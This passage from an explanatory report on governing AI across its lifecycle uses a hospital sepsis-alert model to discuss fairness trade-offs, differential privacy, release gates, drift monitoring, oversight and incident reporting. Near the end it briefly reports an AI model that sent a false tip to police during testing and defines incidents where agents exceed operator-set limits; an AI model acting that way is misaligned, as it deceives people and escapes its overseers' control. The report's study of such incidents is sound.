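| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 50% | 32% |

A patient with sepsis has the same chance of being flagged in either group, and a patient without it has the same chance of a false alarm. But an alert is right half the time in group A and less than a third of the time in group B. Nurses would answer about two false alarms for every true one in group B, and might start to take those alerts less seriously.

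The developer could try to raise precision in group B to 50 per cent. With 45 cases caught, that allows only 45 false alarms among 950 healthy patients, a false-positive rate of 4.7 per cent, so the error rates are no longer equal. If the false-positive rate stayed at 10 per cent, even a model that caught all 50 cases would have a precision of only 34 per cent.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that has the condition. Rearranged, the equation is:

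precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [recall ÷ false-positive rate]

If recall and the false-positive rate are equal in both groups, the last bracket is the same for both, here 9. The first bracket is 1/9 for group A and 1/19 for group B. The right-hand side is therefore 1 for A and 9/19 for B, so precision is 50 per cent for A and 32 per cent for B. If a model catches any cases, all three measures can be equal across the groups only when the base rates are equal or there are no false alarms.

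Chouldechova examined a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were right, because the groups reoffended at different rates. In data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

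The same difficulty arises with risk scores before anyone sets a threshold. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 20 per cent of the people given a 20 per cent risk in each group turn out to have the condition. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibrated scores cannot have equal averages across groups both among people with the condition and among people without it, unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

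Base rates are unequal in real hospitals too. At its balanced threshold, the model in the US study had a recall of 82.4 per cent and a false-positive rate of 19.3 per cent. If those rates were the same for both sexes, Chouldechova's equation would give a precision of about 9 per cent for women and 14 per cent for men.

### Choosing a measure before training

The conflict follows from the base rates, so the hospital can predict it at the design stage, as soon as it has a rough count of cases by group. It should choose the measure then, for the same reason that it should set its limits before testing.

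*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a fairness measure according to the consequences of the decision. Equal recall, meaning equal shares of missed cases across groups, may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. Equal false-positive rates matter more for a decision to detain someone, because each false positive detains a person who would not have offended. Calibration matters for a score that a physician reads directly. The sepsis alert is closest to the screening test, so equal recall is the most defensible choice. The hospital should still set a minimum precision, or nurses could face more false alarms than they can answer.

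Two approaches partly avoid the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies the conditions to separate outputs, so that the scores are calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates. A doctor could then trust a score of 20 per cent equally in both groups, though the alerts would still differ in precision. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) accepts approximate equality, which leaves a range of models that come close on several measures. A model that caught 43 of the 50 cases in group B with 52 false alarms would be within five points of group A on all three measures. But the same gap is proportionally larger when rates are low. The false-positive rate in group B would be 5.5 per cent, little more than half that in group A.

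Small samples can produce a gap by chance, but they can also hide a real one. *P-WIN deployment*, an evaluation of a model for a children's intensive care unit, reports that the model "exhibited fairness" because no difference between groups was statistically significant. Yet its recall was 83 per cent for white patients and 57 per cent for black patients (p = 0.07). That 26-point gap is large, and there were too few cases to tell whether it was real. The hospital should require the developer to show that any gap is probably smaller than the limit, which is a stricter test than finding no significant difference.

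### Privacy, and its cost to small groups

Removing names does not make a dataset anonymous, as the census results show. A trained model can leak information too, since an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, so that no one person's records can change the result very much. Formally, a training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's records and any set of possible results *S*:

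probability of a result in *S* with that person ≤ *e*^ε × probability of a result in *S* without that person

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient was in the data. Seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 per cent if ε is 0.1, 73 per cent if it is 1, and 99.995 per cent if it is 10. Many methods also allow a small probability, called delta, that this limit fails.

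A supplier can truthfully advertise differential privacy while guaranteeing almost no privacy. NIST gives the example of a vendor who claims that its software makes re-identification impossible, and notes that a lack of standards can make the technique hard to use well. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess such claims. A buyer should ask what ε is and what the guarantee counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers a single hospital visit, the limit on privacy loss is ten times as high for a patient with ten visits.

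The noise affects small groups most. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of sepsis cases in each patient group, using a standard method with ε at 0.1. Each published count will be off by 10 on average. That is an error of 1 per cent for a group with 1,000 cases, but 50 per cent for a group with 20.

Training works in a similar way. The most common method, DP-SGD, caps how far each record can adjust the model at each step, then adds noise to the sum of the adjustments. Patients unlike the majority tend to need larger adjustments, so the cap removes more of what the model could learn from them. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives this effect mathematically for simple models. It finds that a group's error falls as its share of the data grows, and that the cap and differences in the data also contribute to the gap in error between groups.

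Researchers still disagree about how large the loss is in practice. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier research which found that private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than others, and later work which attributed this to developers reusing settings tuned for ordinary training. A review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), concludes that the effect depends heavily on context, and that most studies tested fairness at only one level of privacy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) tested private training combined with several methods for improving fairness. Privacy risk fell for every group, but the loss of accuracy varied by method, group and dataset.

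The sepsis developer should therefore train the model at several values of ε and report recall for each group at each value. If recall for a small group drops below the limit at the hospital's preferred ε, each remedy has a drawback. Raising ε weakens privacy for everyone, and collecting more records from the small group puts more of its members' privacy at risk. The hospital could also exclude that group from the intended use, which protects its members from a poor model but means they would not benefit if the model were improved.

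### Explaining and documenting the model

Li and colleagues distinguish explainability, which concerns how a model reaches its decisions, from transparency, which means disclosing information about the system's whole lifecycle. Explanation methods can be global, showing which inputs matter across all patients, or local, explaining one prediction. A local explanation might show that a patient's score rose mainly because of a fast pulse and a high white-cell count. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, such as a pulse below 100.

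These explanations describe the model, which may be wrong about the patient. Many are approximations made by varying the inputs and watching the output. Two methods can rank the same inputs differently, and when two measurements usually rise together, a method may attribute the output to either one. A plausible explanation can make a nurse trust a mistaken alert.

Explanations are more useful for suggesting what to test. If the sepsis model relies heavily on laboratory test orders, it may be detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. An explanation alone could not measure how much early warning the model gives. Dutta and colleagues tested this by using only the predictions made before staff ordered particular tests or treatments. When they cut off the data at the first order for lactic acid, a blood test often ordered when staff suspect sepsis, the model ranked a case above a non-case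 75 per cent of the time, down from 89 per cent. Cutting off the data at orders for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no such fall.

The developer records the results in a Model Card, the counterpart of the Data Card. The Model Card lists the model's intended and excluded uses, its training data, its performance by group and its known limits. For the sepsis model, it should also include the alert threshold, the cost ratio used to set it and the value of ε.

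### What a gate before release should ask to see

The reviewer at the gate should be someone who did not build the model and who has the authority to stop its release. A completed Model Card is not enough, because its authors chose what to put in it. The reviewer should ask for:

- The requirements and thresholds, with proof that the team fixed them before it saw any test results.
- Permission for each source of data, and the chart review of labels by patient group.
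- Test results for the exact model version and settings that the hospital will use, as counts as well as percentages.
- A list of groups the team left out of the fairness test. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, on treatment for opioid addiction, covers only two of the nine racial categories in its data because many of the others had too few patients.
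- Recall for each group at several values of ε, if the developer used private training.
- Every requirement the model failed, with the name of the person who proposes to accept the failure and their reasons.

The reviewer should also recalculate at least one result from the raw test data. If the sepsis model meets its limits on general wards but fails in intensive care, the reviewer can approve it for general wards only, provided the hospital can switch off the alerts everywhere else.

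## What do the principles require at release and during use?

A reviewer's approval covers one version of a model, but the developer may want to release another a few weeks later. Some organisations therefore automate part of the review by turning written rules into short programs that check every update and can block its release. Engineers call this practice "policy as code".

### From a written rule to an automatic check

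For the sepsis model, the written rule might allow a gap of at most five percentage points in recall (the share of true cases that trigger an alert) between any two patient groups. The developer's testing software saves its results in a file with a fixed layout, and an engineer rewrites the rule so that a computer can compare it with that file. In plain words, the result might be:

```
allow the release only if
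    the test report names exactly this version of the model
    and it covers every patient group on the agreed list
    and the upper confidence limit on the recall gap is at most 5 points
    and the hospital's medical director has signed
otherwise block it
```

A policy engine, such as the open-source program Open Policy Agent, applies the rule each time someone submits an update. The final line makes the check "fail closed", meaning that missing evidence blocks a release just as a bad result does. Otherwise a developer could pass the fairness rule by skipping the fairness test.

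The confidence limit allows for chance. Suppose the model catches 83 per cent of cases in one group and 81 per cent in another. With 1,000 cases in each group, the upper 95 per cent limit on the gap is about 4.8 points, so the update passes. With 300 cases in each, the limit is about 7.2 points, so the engine blocks it.

Each check leaves an evidence record. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a literature review by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), describes several designs for such records. In one, every record links a legal obligation to the control that meets it, the check that tested the control and the resulting evidence. The software can export the record in OSCAL, a standard machine-readable format for security controls, so an auditor could start from an article of the AI Act and find the test that a particular version passed. Another design, GovernAI, can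 also withdraw a deployed model that breaks a rule.

A policy engine compares numbers in a file and cannot check whether the labels behind them were right. Its rules also go out of date. If the hospital opens a children's ward and nobody adds children to the agreed list, every later update will pass without a test of how well it works for them. Anyone who can edit the rule can bypass it, so changes to it should need approval from someone outside the development team.

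### Linking data, code and model with hashes

The first condition in the rule needs a reliable way to identify a version. Engineers use a hash rather than a file name, because someone can change a file's contents and keep its name. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents. Changing one blood-pressure reading among a million produces a completely different hash.

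To link a whole project, the developer separately hashes the training records, the cleaning code, the training settings and the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), then joins those hashes and hashes the result to get a single "root" hash. Before release, the hospital recalculates the root and compares it with the one on file. If someone relabelled a patient after the approval, the records' hash and the root will both differ, and comparing the individual hashes will show which file changed.

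The root is useful only if the developer cannot secretly replace it. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system called HvCoSS that writes the root to a distributed ledger, a record that several parties hold copies of. For one company and one hospital, it may be enough for the hospital to keep its own copy of the root.

Matching hashes show that the files are the ones the developer registered, but not that the registered data was accurate or free of tampering, since poisoned records have valid hashes too. They also do not prove that the weights came from training on those records. Checking this would require repeating the training, and even an honest repeat can give slightly different weights because training often involves random choices.

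### Sign-off, instructions and staged release

Software can check a threshold, but a person has to decide whether an earlier warning is worth the extra false alarms, which is why the rule above requires the medical director's signature. For the signature to be more than a formality, the director must be able to refuse, and the record should list the evidence they saw and any failed requirement they accepted. If every small update required a signature, the director would soon sign automatically. One framework in the review by Nirujan and colleagues reserves human approval and the strictest tests for higher-risk releases and checks lower-risk ones less strictly.

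The developer must also tell the deployer how to use the system. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must cover its purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. For the sepsis model, the company should state that it tested the model on adults in general wards, which units to use for each laboratory value, and how many cases in each patient group the test included. It should also list changes that would make the test results unreliable, such as a new laboratory method, because the hospital will know about those changes before the company does.

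A staged release limits the harm from problems that testing missed. The hospital can first run the model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did in their study of the Epic model. This shows the model's accuracy on live data before its alerts affect anyone's treatment. The next stage is to turn on the alerts in one ward to see how nurses respond, which a silent run cannot show.

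Using the system on a single ward can show that alerts go to the wrong telephone, but it produces too few cases to measure fairness. If the ward has 200 patients a month and 3 per cent develop sepsis, there will be about six cases a month, and reaching 1,000 will take almost 14 years. The hospital should therefore combine results across wards as the release widens, and keep the previous version ready in case it has to switch back.

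### Kinds of drift

*ML Monitoring and Drift Detection*, an engineering guide, distinguishes three forms of drift that can occur once the model is in use, each with different symptoms. The table applies them to the sepsis model.

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of sepsis for a given set of inputs | A new cancer ward brings patients with unusual blood counts |
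| Concept drift | The chance of sepsis for a given set of inputs | The mix of inputs | A new bacterial strain makes the same early readings more dangerous |
| Label shift | The overall rate of sepsis | What patients with and without sepsis look like | A bad winter doubles the number of cases |

Real changes often combine these types of shift. The hospital can detect covariate shift within hours because it already has the inputs. Detecting concept drift usually requires knowing which patients developed sepsis, and confirming that reliably may take weeks of chart review.

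When an alert prompts early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. This distorts these labels as well as the data for retraining, and makes the model appear less precise as nurses respond better. Withholding alerts for some patients would give a cleaner comparison, but could be unethical if the alerts save lives.

Some monitoring systems use substitute labels. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares the output of imaging models with diagnoses that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports, and staff at each site can review the disagreements. Nirujan and colleagues point out that the extracted diagnoses can be wrong, so a hospital using this method also has to check the language model.

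### The population stability index

While the hospital waits for labels, it can compare the model's current scores with those from testing. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The developer divides the scores into ranges, called bins, and calculates:

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose in testing 25 per cent of patients had low scores, 50 per cent had middle scores and 25 per cent had high scores. This month the shares are 15, 50 and 35 per cent.

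| Risk score | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.085** |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so the monitor raises no alarm at 0.085. But the share of patients with high scores has risen by 40 per cent. If every high score triggers an alert, nurses now have 40 per cent more alerts to answer.

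The PSI does not show why the scores rose. Patients may be sicker, or a faulty sensor may be reading every pulse too high. The PSI also does not account for the number of patients. Chance alone would produce a PSI as high as 0.085 about one time in five with 40 patients, but almost never with 1,000.

The result also depends on the choice of bins. If the developer merged the low and middle bins, the same scores would give a PSI of only 0.048.

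A hospital-wide figure can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose one clinic treats 5 per cent of patients and its blood results stop reaching the model, so that its patients' scores shift from 25/50/25 to 65/30/5. The clinic's PSI is 0.81, far above the usual alarm levels. If scores elsewhere stay the same, the PSI for the whole hospital is only 0.002. The developer should calculate the PSI for each ward and patient group, as with the fairness tests before release.

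The model can become less accurate even when the PSI is zero. For example, if a new bacterial strain makes the same readings more dangerous, the scores stay the same while the model misses more cases. Measures of average change can also miss a deliberate attack that alters only a few inputs.

### Choosing a measure, and what monitors have achieved

The conventional alarm levels are not specific to sepsis. *Augur* (2022) proposes choosing measures and thresholds during development by studying how the model responds to drift. The developer adds controlled amounts of drift to test data, calculates several measures and sees which ones change when accuracy falls. For the sepsis model, this might show that recall becomes unacceptable at a PSI of 0.06, so an alarm at 0.1 would come too late.

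Nirujan and colleagues report that no single measure was best in Augur's tests. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the proportions in two distributions, could give an early sign of change when data varied over time. (The PSI is the sum of this divergence in both directions.) Energy distance, which compares how far apart records are within and between two datasets, rose more steadily as the model deteriorated. A developer could use the first as an early warning and the second to confirm that the change is lasting. But the method covers only the kinds of drift that the developer thinks to simulate.

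*Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* (Reda, Taie and Shaheen, 2025) describes a very fast monitoring system for models that detect phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal information. The system tracks how much each input contributes to the model's decisions, replaces inputs that become unreliable and retrains the model when it finds drift.

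In tests on large streams of phishing data, the system detected drift and started to recover within 18 seconds. Comparable platforms took more than 90 seconds or relied on manual intervention, which the researchers simulated as taking 300 seconds. After an attack, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, returned to above 0.99. Separately, the system handled more than 2,300 requests a second, each in under 50 milliseconds.

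A hospital could not expect similar speed. A phishing detector handling 2,300 requests a second receives about 41,000 in 18 seconds. A hospital with 100 new patients a day would need more than a year to see that many.

Retraining is often not a reliable substitute for monitoring. In *Matchmaker*, Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues studied two models in use at a large cloud-computing provider and found that accuracy fell by up to 40 per cent despite frequent retraining. Retraining can also reduce accuracy further if the cause is a fault in the data. For example, if the laboratory starts reporting a value in different units, a model retrained on a mixture of old and new units learns from inconsistent values.

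### Tracing a shift to its source

An engineer who sees a drift alarm has to find out what caused it before choosing a remedy. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping how each part of a system affects the next. The engineer uses the map to find which subsystem the shift started in, which team owns it, and which of its components changed. If no component changed, the engineer checks whether something in the outside world could explain the shift.

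Suppose the sepsis model's alerts double overnight. The map might show that the scores rose because the inputs changed, while the model still gives the same scores for the same inputs. The data team then uses the map of its own pipeline to look for a failed job or a changed setting. If it finds neither, it checks for outside causes, such as the closure of a nearby hospital, which may have sent older patients to this one.

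Several changes may happen at once, so the method needs a way to divide the effect among them. Leest and colleagues suggest Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. Suppose recall fell from 82 to 70 per cent after both the patient mix and the data pipeline changed. A simulation with only the new patients gives 78 per cent, and one with only the new pipeline gives 73.

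| | If this change came first | If it came second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patient mix | 82 → 78, a loss of 4 | 73 → 70, a loss of 3 | 3.5 points |
| New data pipeline | 82 → 73, a loss of 9 | 78 → 70, a loss of 8 | 8.5 points |

The averages add up to the full loss of 12 points, and they suggest repairing the pipeline first.

Leest and colleagues had not yet tested their maps, and they list controlled experiments and case studies as future work. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) tested a related method on synthetic and real data, including medical images. That method assumes that someone already knows the correct map of causes, but in a hospital the fault may lie in a connection missing from the map.

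Evidence on monitoring in live systems is scarce across the field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. It also found that software does most of the detecting, while people still do much of the work of investigating alarms and deciding what to do.

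### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A hospital could appear to comply by writing a procedure that requires a nurse to review every alert.

Whether a nurse can check the alerts properly depends on the workload. At the balanced threshold in the study by Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 hospital visits would produce about 24 correct alerts and 187 false ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, nurses need about 35 hours to check them all. If managers have not scheduled that time, nurses will rush the checks or dismiss alerts unread, and will not really be overseeing the system.

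Reviewing alerts also does not help patients who never trigger one. In the same 1,000 visits, the model would miss about five cases of sepsis. To find them, someone has to review a sample of patients with low scores, and nurses must feel free to call a doctor when the model shows no risk.

The hospital can test whether its oversight works. It should log how long nurses take over each alert and how often they disagree with the model. If nurses never disagree, they may be accepting whatever it recommends. If they dismiss almost every alert, the alerts are probably wasting their time. In a training exercise, the hospital can include cases it knows the model gets wrong and count how many the nurses catch. An outside assessor can also compare the written procedure with what staff do. The assurance process that Kim and colleagues designed has separate interview questions for each role, including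 end-users.

Engineers face a similar problem with drift alarms. Nirujan and colleagues summarise research reporting that some teams ignore or switch off monitors that raise many alarms with little guidance. They suggest selective oversight, which saves human attention for the cases that need it most. For the sepsis model, a doctor might review patients whose scores are close to the threshold or whose readings are unlike the training data.

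Some systems must act faster than a person could react. SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian-detecting emergency brake for cars, checks whether each camera image resembles those it was designed for. If an image does not, a safety mechanism can stop the model's output from directly controlling the car. People still oversee such a system by setting its limits beforehand and reviewing its records afterwards.

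### Complaints and appeals

Patients and staff may notice problems that the monitors miss. A complaint route needs a named person to receive reports, a deadline for replying and access to the logs. Complaints should also go to the monitoring team, because five from one ward may be the first sign of drift. Some research suggests that user reports can help developers find kinds of error they had not recognised.

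An appeal goes further because it asks someone to change a decision. A family refused housing assistance can appeal only if it learns that an AI system contributed to the refusal and if someone has the power to reverse that refusal. For many high-risk uses, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Article 86 applies to the uses listed in Annex III, so it would probably not cover the sepsis model if the model falls under the Act as a medical device.

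An appeal also does little to help a patient whose sepsis the model missed. The patient may not know that the hospital used a model, and any review would come after the harm was done. For a system like this, it matters more that staff can report a missed case quickly and without fear of blame, and that the report reaches the company.

### Reporting incidents

Some failures are serious enough to report outside the organisation. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. The hospital might have to report a death to a regulator, and might choose to warn other hospitals that use the same model.

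Different kinds of incident call for different responses. In slides on the public AI Incident Database, McGregor divides incidents into three kinds: accidents, security incidents that target the AI system, and misuse by people who intend harm. These can overlap. For example, McGregor also counts misuse as a security incident when someone gets a model to comply with a harmful request it is supposed to refuse.

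NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. The agency's announcement, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the new federal term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, lists several areas that need work:

- NIST's main guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, needs updating for attacks on AI, although the agency revised it only in 2025.
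- Model developers need more resources to help them prepare for incidents.
- Organisations need better ways to monitor systems, collect evidence and share information about incidents.
- Developers, deployers and users need clearer responsibilities and better coordination.

The last gap would affect the sepsis model. If patients in one ward start to die of sepsis without an alert, the hospital has their records, but the company has the details of the model. Each may wait for the other to act unless they have agreed who investigates and who preserves the logs.

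NIST plans one strand of work on attacks and another on misuse or malfunction, according to its slides *AI Incident Management*. The second strand would cover a sepsis model that fails after a laboratory change. But it concentrates on harm to national security and public safety, so a slow decline in one hospital's model may get little attention.

US agencies have since published more detailed guidance for the most capable systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and the federal security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, which take actions through software tools with limited supervision. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes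 significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. It also defines near-misses as events that could foreseeably have led to such an incident but did not.

Hospitals could record near-misses too. If a nurse recognises sepsis in a patient whom the model scored as low-risk, the patient may not be harmed, but the case reveals the same weakness in the model as a death would. Near-misses are usually more common than disasters, so recording them gives the developer more evidence, sooner.

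Reporting deadlines raise a further problem. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

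A reporting deadline that starts at detection cannot shorten the delay before detection. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, or ten days if someone has died. (For medical devices, most reports go through separate device rules.) A company with poor monitoring could therefore meet every deadline while harm continued for months. An incident report should state when the event began, when someone detected it and when the company notified those affected, so that a regulator can see where the delay arose.

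Hoefer also notes that a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. A report of what engineers knew, and when, helps others prevent a repeat but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies may therefore report less than they know unless the rules offer some protection for early and honest reports. Too much protection, however, would make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

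### Retirement

If the developer cannot repair a model, or the hospital no longer needs it, the hospital has to switch it off. Under NIST's framework, organisations should have a process for retiring systems safely (Govern 1.7) and assign responsibility for deactivating one that no longer performs as intended (Manage 2.4). The hospital should decide before release what would trigger suspension or retirement. For example, it might suspend the alerts if recall stays below 70 per cent for two months, and retire the model if the company stops supporting it.

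Switching off the model can create risks. Nurses who have relied on alerts for three years may have stopped making some of their own checks, so the hospital should bring back manual screening before the alerts end. Other software may also depend on the model's scores. If a bed-planning program keeps using the last score it received, it will treat old scores as current.

Some records must be kept after the model is retired. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and deployers to keep its logs for at least six months. Investigators may also need the model itself to find out why it missed a case. But keeping the model prolongs the risk that an attacker will extract information about the patients in its training data. The contract should therefore state who keeps a secured copy, who may open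 it and when they must delete it.

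## Do organisations carry the principles through every stage?

Many of the tasks described so far are voluntary, at least until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start to apply. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that lists of principles would do much to change how companies design and govern AI. The paper compares AI development with medicine, where a few broad principles have long guided training, codes of conduct and research, and identifies four supports that medicine has and AI lacked.

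### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health. Doctors also have fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to put a patient's interests first, whereas a company owes its main fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to specific rules. The Nuremberg Code on research ethics followed the Nazis' experiments on people, and the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study helped bring about US research rules in the 1970s. Software engineers have no comparable tradition, and they may never learn whom their decisions harmed.

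The other two supports are proven methods and strong accountability. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies turn medical principles into rules for daily work, try those rules on hard cases and punish people who break them. Mittelstadt found no tested equivalent in AI. Agreeing on a principle also does not settle the rules derived from it, because each step involves a new choice. Everyone on the sepsis project may agree that the model should be fair but disagree about whether to equalise recall or precision, so someone has to defend that choice separately.

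Defenders of principles reply that this criticism asks too much of them. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) calls such criticisms unfair, because much principle-based work is a community's effort to make AI systems function more in line with ethical values. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) says that principles give developers a common vocabulary. It also borrows two procedures from medical ethics: "specification", which narrows a principle to fit a case, and "balancing", which weighs conflicting principles under six conditions. But it concedes that AI development differs greatly from medicine, which may limit how well these procedures work.

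*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists now consider high-level principles insufficient at best. It also argues against treating AI as a separate moral domain that needs its own new principles. A hospital that accepted this argument might start with the standards it already applies to diagnostic tests.

### The evidence from industry

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of these studies, on average 27 per study, and ran controlled experiments in only two. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the toolkits they discuss.

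Researchers can learn from an interview that an engineer knows about a fairness policy, but they would need the team's records to find out whether it ran the fairness test before every release. People who agree to talk about responsible AI also probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

The studies cover few parts of the world. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for how few. In one passage, about 80 per cent of the papers include participants from the US and 38.5 per cent include participants from the UK or Europe, but in another the figures are 38 per cent for the US and 14 per cent for the UK. The US comes first in both. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, so the findings are weak evidence about companies in China or India.

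### Awareness, specialists and training

Developers have become more aware of the principles. In many studies from 2019 to 2022, developers had not seen fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed that their systems raised no such issues. Participants in later studies could more often explain why fairness and explainability mattered. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the change may come from who took part. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

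Companies have also started to give the work to specialists. Early studies describe developers who discovered possible bias "by happenstance" or discussed it informally. Since 2023, researchers have found responsible-AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, as well as teams that regularly test for fairness using set procedures. Some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation. Some companies use fairness toolkits daily, whereas few practitioners knew of them before 2022. But some of the later studies recruited fairness specialists, who are more likely than most engineers to have a testing procedure.

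These changes supply some of the professional norms that AI lacked in 2019, but skills have not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 papers report gaps in expertise or training, even among people whose job is responsible AI. This count doesn't show what share of companies have the problem. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) similarly observes that software engineers generally know the principles but have trouble applying them.

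Deng and colleagues describe practitioners in a 2022 study who tried to make a model fair by deleting sex from the data. This would achieve little on the sepsis project, because other measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, differ between men and women and would still strongly indicate a patient's sex.

In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Fairness measures often conflict, so someone who picks one after seeing the results can make many unfair models look acceptable.

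### Competing aims

Better training would not remove the conflict of aims that Mittelstadt described. More than 120 papers also report that companies prioritise responsible AI below other AI development. Specialists describe understaffed teams, insecure jobs and evaluations limited to the time the product schedule leaves. Start-ups have even less room for this work, because a delay can threaten their survival.

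Baldassarre and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners, 23 in writing and 11 in interviews. Seventeen said their team had not fixed a trustworthiness problem after finding it, twelve said the team had fixed it, and five said a third party had handled it. Of the twelve people who answered a further question about obstacles, seven said a fix would have taken too long and six expected it to make the system perform worse, for instance by reducing accuracy. None said that nobody knew how to solve the problem.

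That last answer seems to conflict with the evidence of poor training, but the participants were unusually well prepared. Baldassarre and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and looked for practitioners with some knowledge of trustworthy AI, and 41 per cent of the participants had a doctorate. People can also wrongly believe they know the remedy, as did the practitioners who deleted sex from their data. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, the true share of unfixed problems could plausibly lie anywhere between a third and two-thirds.

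Customers can make responsible AI commercially worthwhile. Deng and colleagues report that explainability work gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. A hospital, for example, has duties to its patients that its software supplier lacks, but a contract that limits missed cases gives the supplier a financial reason to share the hospital's aim.

### What the law has changed

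Practitioners seem to pay most attention to privacy, the principle with the best-known law behind it. Four studies compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all four. European participants often traced their awareness to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In the survey by Baldassarre and colleagues, 20 of the 34 people had dealt with privacy in their projects, but only 13 with fairness. The law may not fully explain this, since privacy is also an older and more familiar concern in software.

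Legal pressure does not guarantee competent work, however. A few studies looked at finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

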